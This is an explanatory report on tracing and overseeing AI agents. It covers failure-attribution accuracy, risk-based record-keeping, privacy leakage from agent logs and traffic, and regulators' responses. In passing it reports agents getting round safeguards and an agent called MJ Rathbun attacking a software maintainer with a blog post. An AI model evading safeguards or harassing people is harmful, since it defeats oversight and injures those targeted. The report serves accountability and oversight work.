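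Later studies used fuller records, new methods or better models. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures and recorded what each agent had received as well as what it wrote. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight methods. Its own method examines how each agent used information from earlier steps, because an agent that gives a wrong answer may only be passing on another's mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on Who&When.

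| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zhang and colleagues** | GPT-4o on Who&When, best result for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| **Chen and colleagues** | 220 failures with full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| **Guo and colleagues** | 1,228 failures, average over five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| **Zheng and colleagues** | Newer models on short Who&When logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
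| **Zheng and colleagues** | Newer models on long Who&When logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |

The 57.6% figure is inflated because researchers had planted the errors in most of that test's failures. On the long logs from Who&When, where the errors arose naturally, BLADE found the right step only 31.0% of the time. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that first filters out irrelevant parts of a log. This method identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 50.0% of the time.

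These tools can suggest where an investigator should look first, but they are still too unreliable to settle a dispute about one incident. They work better across many incidents. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods could identify which agent in a system made decisive mistakes most often. That helps a company repair its system, but it wouldn't help the restaurant owner much.

Accuracy also depends on what the log contains. In Chen and colleagues' test, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% when the log left out the agents' inputs and details of the system's setup. They also found that developers couldn't reliably explain at least 21% of the Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone.

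*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how well five models could diagnose artificial failures from records. With full records, the models found the step where the error began between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. With records that mostly listed events and whether they had succeeded, the models still detected almost every failure but found where it began at most 0.5% of the time. A deployer that kept only such a list to protect its users' privacy might know that an order had gone wrong but be unable to find out why.

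### Why attribution is not liability

Researchers also define the cause of a failure in different ways. Suppose the purchasing app had a second agent that checked addresses, and it missed the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues would blame the agent that copied the address, because correcting that mistake would have saved the order. Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent, because the order could still have been saved until the check failed.

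Attribution connects an action to an agent, and the agent to a person or company. Liability is a legal judgement about who must pay compensation or face punishment. Arbel and colleagues describe identification as a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold someone liable. Even with a perfect record of the fish order, a court deciding who should pay the restaurant might have to consider whether the start-up should have built in an address check, or whether the office manager should have read the order before confirming it.

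Records can help after an agent causes harm because, as Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents*, logs can connect the agent's behaviour to the user's choices. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted user who has logged in properly. In that case, the agent may have worked as intended, and the log would direct attention to the user.

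How precisely a victim needs to trace the harm also depends on the law. If deployers had to pay for every mistaken order, regardless of fault, the restaurant owner would need to identify only the start-up, not which of its agents made the mistake or at which step. If the law required proof of carelessness, the details in the log would matter much more.

### False accusations

If an attacker sent spam under the ID of the office manager's agent, the complaints would lead to her. Chan and colleagues warn against relying on an ID alone and say that everyone who can see an ID should ideally be able to see when someone has compromised it.

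Even an agent's name can mislead. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home network, an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorises one of the connections, but nobody claims the agent. The name points to Claude's developer, although any program could have used it.

AI investigators might also make false accusations. Zhu and Pu tested five models on pairs of failures that had different origins but looked identical in the records the models received. The correct answer was that the evidence didn't identify a single origin. Two of the models named one in every case, even when told to check that the evidence was sufficient. The same instructions reduced unsupported answers from the other three models by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points.

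Investigators can reduce the danger by comparing an ID with records from other sources. Suppose the fish order carried the ID of the office manager's agent, but the start-up's log contained no such order. Either somebody stole the ID or the start-up deleted the entry. The network address in the wholesaler's records could help to settle which, by showing whether the order came from the start-up's usual servers.

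## How much visibility should each agent require?

Overseers can't explain a failure from a log that leaves out too much, but requiring full records of every agent would also cover millions of harmless tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more information about riskier activities. For example, agents that trade on financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as human traders do. They would also prioritize visibility into businesses' agents over private individuals' agents, and they mention a rule that would apply only to businesses above a certain size.

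Few people would object to this principle, known as proportionality, but nobody can apply it without first deciding how to measure risk.

### Four ways to measure risk

A regulator could base the required visibility on an agent's autonomy, the stakes of a single action, the agent's domain, or the scale of its use. The same agents can rank very differently depending on the measure, as some hypothetical cases show.

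| Agent | Autonomy | Stakes of one action | Domain | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorts a family's 40,000 photographs into folders without asking anything** | High | Low | Private life | One agent |
| **Fills in bank transfers, each of which an accountant approves** | Low | High | Finance | One agent |
| **Books meeting rooms for a hospital** | High | Low | Health care | A few agents |
| **Buy concert tickets for a reseller** | High | Low | Shopping | 500 agents |

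Autonomy alone should not determine how detailed an agent's records are. The photo sorter is the most autonomous agent and the transfer agent the least, but the transfer agent needs more detailed records. A photograph in the wrong folder does little harm, and a full record would contain the family's private pictures. One wrong digit in an account number could send $80,000 to a stranger, and the accountant might approve the transfer without noticing.

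The stakes would rise if the photo sorter could also delete pictures or post them online, because a single mistake might then be permanent.

An agent's domain is easy to establish before it starts work, but a rule for all health care agents would treat one that books meeting rooms the same as one that sets medicine doses. Chan and colleagues suggest a narrower version that prioritizes particular tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals. Scale is the only criterion that would identify the ticket reseller as needing more visibility.

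### How recent frameworks grade autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the user's remaining role. The purchasing app could work at any of them.

| Level | User's role | How the office manager might order fish |
|---|---|---|
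| **1** | Operator | She places the order herself and asks the agent to compare prices |
| **2** | Collaborator | She and the agent divide the work, and she can take over its part |
| **3** | Consultant | The agent plans and places the order, but asks her what she prefers |
| **4** | Approver | The agent asks her only when it gets stuck or before a step such as paying |
| **5** | Observer | The agent does everything, and she can only watch it or switch it off |

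Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. Agents certified for levels 4 and 5 might face stricter tests of how they plan. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies to assess the agents they build, adopts the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

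But Feng and colleagues also give reasons not to equate autonomy with risk. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day unsupervised and have little effect. A level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes account of this by separating how likely an agent is to cause harm from how severe the harm would be. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy and task complexity as affecting only the likelihood. Severity depends on factors such as the domain, the agent's access to sensitive data, and whether its actions are reversible. Access to outside systems affects both likelihood and severity. The photo sorter may well make more mistakes than the transfer agent, but its mistakes matter less.

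IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and to prioritise monitoring activities such as payments and database changes. Monitoring under its framework therefore varies with risk, but every agent should have a unique identity tied to a user, a department or a supervising agent. Identifying every agent is reasonable inside a company, which already knows who its staff are, but would be much more intrusive on the open internet. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

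IMDA also describes how two companies grade their agents. One of them, the drug company MSD, uses five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those near the top may also need technical review and testing. For the highest levels, MSD is installing software that enforces its rules while an agent runs.

Dayos, a software company, grades tasks instead of agents. It scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

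| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | Resetting a password | Resolve the request with the user, leaving a record of its reasoning that a reviewer may audit later |
| **30%** | Repairing a faulty connection between two systems | Propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| **10%** | Changing security settings | Nothing |

These grades depend on judgement. Dayos classes a password reset as fully reversible, but if the agent reset a password for an impostor, nobody could undo what the impostor had read before the reset was reversed.

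### Can anyone measure autonomy?

Researchers don't agree on what to measure. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists scales based on how well an agent performs tasks, on the agent's role and on the user's role. A very capable agent that asks permission for every step would rank high on a scale based on performance and low on one based on the user's role.

Feng and colleagues say that evaluation of agents' autonomy is lacking, and they sketch a test. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't succeed often enough, a helper approves or rejects its actions in the next round, and becomes more involved in each round after that. The agent's autonomy level depends on the least help it needs to succeed.

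This test partly measures competence. An agent that never asks for help but often fails would not pass the first round, so it could receive a lower grade than a more competent agent that works in the same way. A regulator may have more reason to worry about the less competent agent.

Autonomy can also change during a task. The office manager might approve five orders one by one and then tell the app to stop asking. It also varies between users of the same product. According to Anthropic's figures, experienced Claude Code users let it act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as new users. A certificate that sets a maximum level of autonomy would still be valid after a change during a task, but it would put careful and careless users in the same class. The developer would also have to renew the certificate to keep it valid whenever they gave the agent a new tool or moved it to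 a different environment.

These problems make autonomy a poor basis for deciding which agents need records, but it can help in deciding what the records should contain. An accountant who approves every one of an agent's transfers can explain part of what happened, but if the agent works alone, its log may be the only account. Similarly, Dayos keeps the agent's reasoning for requests that no engineer sees.

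### Large payments and contact with people

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues doubt that a universal requirement for IDs is justified. They set priorities by what agents do, and think IDs would be most useful for large financial transactions and contact with people. An ID could help a bank or stockbroker turn away agents that are likely to make mistaken payments, and investigate agents that have made them. Contact with people includes phone calls, online messages and jobs posted on websites where people do small tasks for pay. An agent that can persuade people to act for it can achieve far more than its own tools allow.

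These triggers don't require anyone to grade an agent's autonomy, because the bank can see the amount of a transfer and the telephone company can see that an agent is trying to make a call. They would require an ID for the transfer agent but not for the photo sorter.

Deciding what counts as large is harder, and Chan and colleagues give no figure. A payment of 4,000 euros is trivial for a bank, but an unexpected bill for that amount could be serious for a small restaurant. Contact with people has no obvious unit. A clinic's agent might send 2,000 harmless reminders in a morning, while the agent MJ Rathbun attacked a software maintainer with only a blog post and a reply that linked to it.

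A trigger based on actions may also come too late. If the start-up began recording only when an order exceeded 1,000 euros, it would record the fish order but not the web page the agent had read a few minutes earlier. The start-up could solve this by recording every task in full and deleting each record after a few days unless the task included a large payment. This protects privacy less than making no record, but much more than keeping the record for years.

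### How the US futures regulator uses a threshold

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as corn or gold, at a later date for a price agreed now. It already runs a reporting system that collects more detail about larger activity. Chan and colleagues cite this system as a case where a regulator collects information that identifies people.

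| When | What the CFTC receives |
|---|---|
| **Every trading day** | Each clearing firm's total positions, with all its customers added together (clearing firms settle trades with the exchange) |
| **When a trader's position reaches the reporting level** | Daily reports of that trader's positions, and the names of those who own and control the account |
| **When the CFTC asks** | Details from the trader, such as their business and their links to other accounts |

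The reporting level differs between markets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) set it at 200 contracts for gold and 350 for crude oil, and CustomsMobile, a website that republishes the rules, still listed those figures in May 2025. Once a trader reaches the level in the contracts for any one month, the reports must include their entire position in that commodity. According to the CFTC, these reports usually cover 70% to 90% of open contracts in a market. The regulator can therefore follow most of the market without routinely learning the names of small traders. It can also raise or lower the levels to balance its need for information against the burden on traders.

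Which traders are identified depends on what the threshold counts. The original rules counted contracts still open at the end of the day, so a trader who bought and sold thousands before the close could have escaped notice. Under a 2013 change, clearing firms must also identify accounts with high trading volume. A threshold for agents would raise the same question, because an agent could move a million dollars through an account and leave it empty by evening.

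Futures are unusually easy to count because one gold contract on an exchange is the same as the next. A regulator could add up agents' payments in the same way, but it couldn't sensibly combine payments, emails and deleted files into a single total.

### Five hundred agents below the threshold

Suppose a regulator requires a report whenever an agent spends $10,000 in a day. The ticket reseller's 500 agents each spend $900 on seats for the same concert. Together they spend $450,000, 45 times the threshold, but none of them triggers a report. Each purchase looks like a family buying tickets for an evening out, though the reseller may have bought most of the good seats.

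A threshold of $900 would catch the reseller, but also anyone whose agent buys a sofa. The reseller could then avoid it by running 1,000 agents that spend $450 each, much as some bank customers split up cash deposits to avoid a report.

The futures rules deal with this by generally requiring a broker to treat all accounts that one person holds or controls as a single account (eCFR, *Reports by Reporting Markets, Futures Commission Merchants, Clearing Members, and Foreign Brokers*). Under a similar rule, the reseller's 500 agents would count as one buyer, but somebody would have to know that they all belonged to the same user.

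| Who adds up the spending | What they need | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **The deployer** | Its own list of which agents belong to which account | The user's agents at other deployers |
| **The ticket seller** | A code that all of one user's agents share | Tickets bought elsewhere, and agents with a different code |
| **The regulator** | A way to recognise the same user at every deployer | Agents that the user runs in other people's names |

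The deployer's method reveals the least private information. The deployer already knows which account each agent belongs to, and it need only report users whose agents spend more than $10,000 in total. But if the reseller divided the agents equally among 50 deployers, each would see ten agents spending $9,000 in total, and none would report anything.

Futures traders can exploit the same gap. A trader with 150 gold contracts at each of four brokers would hold 600, three times the reporting level of 200, without reaching that level at any broker. The CFTC therefore also checks clearing firms' total holdings, and asks the exchange about any firm that holds many times the reporting level but reports few large traders. It can also demand information directly from someone who trades through several brokers, though it seldom does. Similarly, a ticket seller could tell the regulator how many seats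 each deployer's agents had bought, without naming any users. The regulator could then ask for more information if a total looked unusual.

To close the gap completely, the regulator would need to recognise each user at every deployer. It couldn't limit this to big spenders, because it can't identify them without first adding up everyone's purchases. Most of the loss of privacy would therefore fall on people who never come near the threshold. The same link that exposed the reseller could connect another person's orders from a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political campaign. For ticket sales, it would be better to let each deployer add up its own users' spending and accept that some resellers will escape detection.

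Some harm comes from the combined actions of many users' agents. If 10,000 landlords used the same app and each landlord's agent raised one rent by $20 a month, tenants would pay $200,000 more every month. Checking each landlord's agents separately would reveal nothing unusual. Overseers could instead group the agents by system identifier, which all of the app's agents share and which doesn't show who the landlords are. But each increase would be too small to trigger a report, so even low-risk agents would need to leave some record. A monthly count of rent increases for each app would be enough to show the pattern.

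## What do an agent's records reveal about its user?

A full record of an agent's work can reveal more about its user than a browsing history, because people tell an agent what they want and why. By contrast, a monthly count of rent increases reveals almost nothing about any one landlord.

Flanagan gives the example of someone looking for a flight. A browsing history would show visits to several airlines' websites. The agent's record might show that the person wanted a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. It would also show which decisions they were willing to leave to the agent. Flanagan points out that nobody involved in the booking needs to know all of this. The airline may have to make arrangements for the medical condition, but it doesn't need to know about the interview.

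Someone can learn about an agent's user by reading the contents of a record, matching an identifier that the agent used at several services, or drawing conclusions from the pattern of the agent's traffic.

### What the contents reveal

The user's instructions normally stay with the deployer and the model provider. Other companies see only the agent's calls to their own tools. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these calls reveal. They invented 1,000 users, each with 17 attributes such as religion and citizenship. For each user, an agent carried out four tasks with real tools, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. Another AI model then had to guess all 17 attributes from the tool calls, without seeing the conversations.

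| What the model saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| **Nothing about the user** | 17.97% |
| **One tool provider's part of a task** | 24.24% |
| **All the tool calls in one task** | 26.25% |
| **All the tool calls in the user's four tasks** | 32.77% |

Most guesses were still wrong. The model correctly recovered only 35 of 16,000 names, phone numbers, email addresses and government numbers, but it named the right religion about half the time. Analyzing four tasks together nearly doubled its advantage over blind guessing. The least expensive of the four models that Duan and colleagues tried cost about one cent per task.

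Nearly all of the useful information came from what the agent entered into its tools and what the tools returned. When the model had only a list of which tools the agent used and in what order, it did worse than with no information. A deployer could therefore protect users fairly well by keeping only a list of events. But Zhu and Pu found that investigators can rarely tell from such a list where an error began, so they need largely the same details that expose the user.

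The users in this experiment were artificial, and an AI model wrote their tasks after reading their full profiles, so real people's tasks may reflect their religion or citizenship less clearly.

### One identifier at many services

Flanagan compares the danger of shared agent identifiers to tracking people across websites. Much of that tracking uses cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser to recognise it later. An advertising company with ads on thousands of sites can use its cookie to follow one browser across all of them. Two shops can't match their records by comparing cookies, because each shop gives the browser a different number. If an agent showed every service the same identifier, the shops could match their records without an advertising company. The user could delete a cookie, but might be unable to change an identifier that the deployer had issued.

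An identifier for a single instance would limit this, because it would change when the user started a new chat. Identifying the user's account or linking all of the user's instances would not limit it.

The shared trace identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would help investigators match records, but anyone else who obtained records with that identifier could match them too.

### What outsiders can infer from traffic

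Some observers can learn about an agent's user without a record or an identifier. Encryption hides the pages an agent reads, but an internet provider can often still see which websites it contacts. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied research agents that run on the user's own computer. These agents typically contacted 70 to 140 websites per question. The researchers gave an AI model the list of sites and asked it to reconstruct the question.

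For the agent that revealed the most, the reconstructed questions scored 0.77 out of 1 for having the same aim as the original question, about 0.74 for needing the same kind of source, and only 0.52 for matching the original question's specific subject. These figures come from just 20 questions, and another AI model did the scoring.

Jeong and colleagues also took profiles of fictional people from an existing data set and had an agent research questions for them over a simulated week. Given only the sites the agent visited, a model typically got 12 to 14 of a person's 32 traits roughly right, and at best 19. The highest scores included 0.98 for health insurance and 0.90 for whether the person was a military veteran. But an observer could often guess both correctly without seeing any traffic, because most people have health insurance and few are veterans.

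Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, instead examined the encrypted traffic between users and specialised agents, such as one for diagnosing diseases. Their software used only the size and timing of the data, and correctly identified which of 50 agents someone was using in 86.7% of cases. They then predicted which of 12 occupational groups each person belonged to from the agents that person used. With three guesses per person, the predictions included the right group for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where AI models are most useful, and for 58.9% of simulated users across all occupations. The figure for 49 real participants was 69.1%. Three random guesses would succeed about 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

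Other work suggests that such methods are less reliable outside the laboratory. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 methods of analysing agents' traffic and found that they often confused tasks that had similar patterns and missed malicious tasks that resembled ordinary ones. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), several providers now disguise the size of their messages, which has defeated one earlier attack. Jeong and colleagues' method fails if the user hides the websites' names, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), though the VPN's operator could then see them.

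Agents can also reveal less about their users. Jeong and colleagues had an agent research five decoy questions alongside each real one. This reduced the score for recovering the real question's aim from 0.77 to 0.57 but required six times as much research. Visiting fewer sites may be a better solution. When the agent used only a tenth of its usual sites, the score fell to 0.61 and its reports were about as good as before.

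An agent that carries no identifier can still reveal information about its user. Websites can also tell some kinds of agent apart by the timing and format of their requests, as *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found with six web agents. This identifies the software rather than the user, so it wouldn't help a victim find the person responsible or a company build a profile of the user.

### Different identifiers for different services

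One technical remedy is to give each service a different identifier for the same agent. Suppose an engineer with epilepsy asks his agent to plan a trip to a job interview at a rival firm, and the agent uses five services to do so.

| Service | What it learns | One shared identifier | Separate identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | His name and a flight to Porto on Friday | `7f3a` | `c81d` |
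| **Hotel** | His name and a stay of one night | `7f3a` | `04be` |
| **Health website** | Somebody is asking about flying with epilepsy | `7f3a` | `92a6` |
| **Job site** | Somebody has an interview at the rival firm | `7f3a` | `e570` |
| **Map service** | Somebody will walk from the hotel to the rival firm | `7f3a` | `3b19` |

With the shared identifier, a data broker that bought all five records could tell the engineer's employer that he had epilepsy and was looking for another job. With separate identifiers, the broker could still match the airline's record to the hotel's by his name. It might also connect the map search to the hotel and the job site through the addresses and the date. It would find it much harder to connect the question about epilepsy to him.

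Separate identifiers therefore work best where the agent reveals little else. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) argues for separate identifiers but warns that AI makes it easier to link even these to the same person. Separate identifiers would also be useless if all five requests carried the same trace identifier, so the deployer would have to change the trace identifier for each service too.

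Anonymous credentials reveal even less about the user. A trusted organisation signs a statement about the user, for instance that it has checked his identity. The agent can then prove to a service that it holds such a statement without showing the statement or the user's name. Each proof looks different, so a service can't tell whether two visits came from the same agent. This protects the user well, but a website can't use the credential to block one misbehaving agent. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* notes that anonymous credentials disrupt established ways of working.

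The job site could likewise check that the agent has permission to book an interview slot for a particular account holder, without learning the engineer's name. The airline would still need his name for the ticket.

All this privacy has a cost for investigators. Suppose the agent malfunctions and floods the hotel and the job site with messages.

| Design | Can the two services match their complaints? | Can an investigator? |
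|---|---|---|
| **Shared identifier** | Yes | Yes, from the services' records |
| **Separate identifiers, with a list kept by the deployer** | Not by identifier | Yes, if the deployer helps |
| **Anonymous credentials that nobody can trace** | No | Only through other evidence, such as payments or network addresses |

For most agents that a deployer runs, separate identifiers with a list linking them look like the best compromise. The deployer could see that both complaints concerned one agent and stop it, while the hotel and the job site would learn nothing about each other's customer. But if the deployer lost the list or refused to help, the two complaints would appear to concern different agents. Someone who runs their own agent would hold the list themselves.

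A Chinese national system for identifying agents shows how easily such protection can be incomplete. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, described it before its launch. The authors work for organisations involved in the system, and they report no measurements of how it performs. A service can check that a verified person stands behind an agent, but doesn't learn who. One state agency knows the person's identity and another knows which agents belong to them, under a reference number that neither gives to any company. (What a state could do with both halves is a separate problem.)

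However, each agent has a public address that stays the same at every service. Companies could therefore pool their records to see everything the engineer's agent did, and his name on the plane ticket would reveal whose agent it was. He et al. acknowledge that the fixed address lets services link an agent's activity, and that more detailed records make this easier. They also acknowledge that a victim can't find out who was behind an agent without a legal process.

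### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and its British counterpart cover information about anyone who can be identified, even indirectly. They still cover the engineer's record if the deployer replaces his name with a code it can match to his account. The deployer needs a legal basis and a stated purpose for keeping the record, and may keep no more than that purpose requires. Information about health or religion has extra protection. A deployer could therefore keep records to investigate accidents, but couldn't freely reuse them to sell advertising.

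New America's *AI Agents and Memory* argues that agents make these rules harder to follow. One instruction can set off requests to dozens of services that the user never sees, so it is unclear what the user has agreed to. Agents also carry information from one purpose to another. In New America's example, a user asks an agent to find a physical therapist. Later, the user applies for disability accommodations, and the agent uses the earlier request to recommend insurance coverage.

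Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), turned its attention to AI agents on 8 October 2026. It had contacted several developers after reports that agents were getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Heaton, a consultant, explains that responsibility for compliance usually lies with the business that uses an agent rather than the company that built it. On that reading, the events company couldn't leave data protection entirely to the start-up behind its purchasing app.

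The ICO also asked businesses for evidence by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the six themes include logging and who is legally responsible for the data, and that the answers will feed into a statutory code. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) describes the detailed questions, which cover logs that reveal tampering, agent IDs with six parts, and keeping sessions separate. The regulator that enforces limits on personal data is therefore also interested in better records of agents, and the code will have to reconcile the two.

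In the meantime, businesses have to apply the general law. The ICO published a report on agents in January, but it explicitly isn't guidance, according to Inside Privacy. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, has discussed agents in a podcast, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but that falls well short of guidance on how long a deployer should keep a log.

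### Promises not to keep logs

Chan and colleagues note that a deployer could avoid many of these problems by choosing to keep no records. If the engineer's deployer deleted everything after the trip, nobody could later steal or demand its copy.

But the promise would cover only that copy. The airline, the hotel and the other services would keep their own records, and the model provider might keep the text its model processed. In the experiment by Duan and colleagues, the calls visible to a single tool provider revealed nearly as much as all the calls in a task. So a promise from the deployer alone may protect the user less than it seems to.

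Users also can't easily check that a deployer has kept its promise. Attestation could show that the deployer was running software that stores no logs, but it couldn't rule out that someone had copied the data elsewhere. He and colleagues prefer systems in which companies never receive a user's identity to ones that rely on companies' promises not to misuse it. That approach works for names, but an agent's software has to read the engineer's instructions to follow them.

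If the agent booked the wrong day, the engineer would also want to know why. The deployer could give him the full record and keep only its hash. He could then decide whether to show the record to an investigator, who could use the hash to check that he hadn't altered it. This would suit a customer with a complaint, but it wouldn't help investigate a fraudster, who would delete the record.

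## Who should be allowed to see which information?

If the user doesn't hold the only copy of an agent's record, somebody has to decide who else may read it. Chan and colleagues recommend giving each party the least access that lets it achieve its legitimate aims. They describe access by its granularity (how much detail the records contain) and its quantity (how many records a party may open).

Suppose a divorce lawyer asks an agent to buy four laptops for her office, and the agent pays a shop $4,000. The purchase would look very different at each level of detail.

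| Granularity | What a reader would see |
|---|---|
| **Aggregated** | Agents made 12,400 laptop purchases in March |
| **De-identified** | On 3 March, user 5813's agent compared six shops and bought four laptops for $4,000 |
| **Identifiable** | The same record with the lawyer's name and address |

Access rules can also differ in how many records they let a party see. The most permissive rule lets a party read every record. A narrower rule allows only approved searches, such as a search for all laptop orders that buyers disputed. Under the strictest rule, a party must specify the record it wants and give a compelling reason for opening it.

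Access rules can set the level of detail in records separately from the number of records shared. A researcher who studies how agents choose shops might receive a million records without names, while a judge might receive one record with names. But removing names doesn't always make records safe to share in bulk. A shop that sold laptops to a lawyer's agent could match "four laptops, $4,000, 3 March" to its own order book and learn which competitors the agent had considered.

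### Who needs to know what about the laptops

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues distinguish parties by how they obtain an agent's ID. Primary parties receive it while dealing with the agent. In the laptop example, these are the lawyer, the shop and probably the bank. Secondary parties, such as regulators and auditors, obtain it later from a primary party or from stored records. The deployer can choose what to send the shop but has much less control over what the shop passes on.

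Nobody has settled what each party should see. This is one plausible division for the laptops.

| Party | What it needs | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop** | The order, a delivery address, proof that the agent may spend $4,000, and a contact for complaints | The lawyer's upper limit of $5,000, or the prices her agent found elsewhere |
| **Bank** | The account, the payee, the amount, and evidence that the lawyer authorised the payment | Which laptops the agent chose, and why |
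| **Deployer** | The lawyer's instructions and the agent's full record, until the time for complaints has passed | Her banking password |
| **Model provider** | The text the model processes, and enough information to detect abuse | The lawyer's name |
| **Regulator** | Numbers of purchases and complaints, and some de-identified records of failures | Names, unless it is investigating a particular user |
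| **Court** | In a dispute about the laptops, the identifiable record of this purchase | The agent's work on her clients' divorces |

The shop should not learn the upper limit, because it could then raise its price. It is harder to keep information from the model provider. If the agent has to type the lawyer's name into an order form, the name will normally be in the text the model processes. The deployer could give the model a placeholder and insert the real name afterwards, but this would fail if the model needed the name to choose between two accounts.

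A court may also need more information as a case proceeds. If the lawyer argued that the app often orders the wrong laptops, other customers' records would become relevant.

### How to enforce the limits

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact without revealing others. In a common design, the deployer adds a long random string to each attribute, hashes each result, and signs the list of hashes. The agent then gives a shop one attribute, such as "may spend $4,000 on this order", along with its random string. The shop computes the hash and finds it in the signed list, which proves that the deployer vouched for the attribute. The shop can't work out other attributes, such as a $5,000 spending limit, from their hashes. The deployer would need to make a new list for each service, or the list would become a shared identifier.

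Chan and colleagues give the example of a system prompt, the standing instructions for a model. It might contain private details and also a jailbreak, which is text designed to make the model ignore its rules. The shop has good reason to want to know if there is one. To protect the private details, the deployer could check the prompt and tell the shop only whether it contains a jailbreak. The shop would then have to trust the deployer's check.

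Kühlewind and Birkholz would also let a deployer register only a record's hash in a transparency log. This keeps the content private, but outsiders can't use the hash to make the deployer produce the record. If a record is short, its content can also be guessed from the hash. For example, if it states only whether the lawyer approved the purchase, anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Adding a random string to the record before hashing it prevents this.

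When the content has to travel with the record, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it to a specific auditor. The shop's software would encrypt the content with the auditor's public key, and only someone with the matching private key could read it. The software could encrypt the trace identifier in the same way if the shop didn't need it. However, somebody would have to choose the auditor before anything went wrong, and anyone who stole the private key could read every record encrypted for that auditor.

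Regulators often need only statistics, but even these can expose individuals. If a regulator publishes how many laptops all 40 law firms in a town bought, and then how many 39 of them bought, anyone can subtract to find out how many the last firm bought. Chan and colleagues mention differential privacy as a remedy, in which the deployer adds a random number to each count before releasing it. The deployer chooses the size of the random numbers so that including or leaving out any one purchase changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the deployer sets ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accuracy.

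With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so the published count reveals very little about whether the lawyer's purchase is in the data. The standard method would give an average error of 10, which hardly matters for a count of 12,400 but makes a count of three useless, so these statistics can't help anyone find a rare fraud. Each new statistic also weakens the protection, and after ten such counts the guaranteed factor rises to about 2.7. If the deployer protects only single purchases, the ticket reseller with 500 agents could still stand out, so the deployer would need to add more noise or limit how many purchases it counts per user.

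For identifiable records, Chan and colleagues suggest that people seeking access should show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. Independent approval seems important when the deployer is a party to the dispute, because the deployer could otherwise reject every request that might embarrass it. If the lawyer claimed that she had asked for only two laptops, an adjudicator could release her request, any confirmation and the order, and keep the rest of the agent's records closed. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an access-controlled search tool that would let auditors look up records by user, agent, tool or period, though nobody has specified it yet.

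### What happened to ChatGPT's logs

A copyright case against OpenAI shows how such limits can fare in court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles, and other publishers joined later. According to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), the publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because they could show how the system used their work. The dispute is about chats, but an agent's record also contains a user's instructions and often much more.

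OpenAI normally let users delete their chats. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence dispute, refused to make the company keep everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would separate them without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

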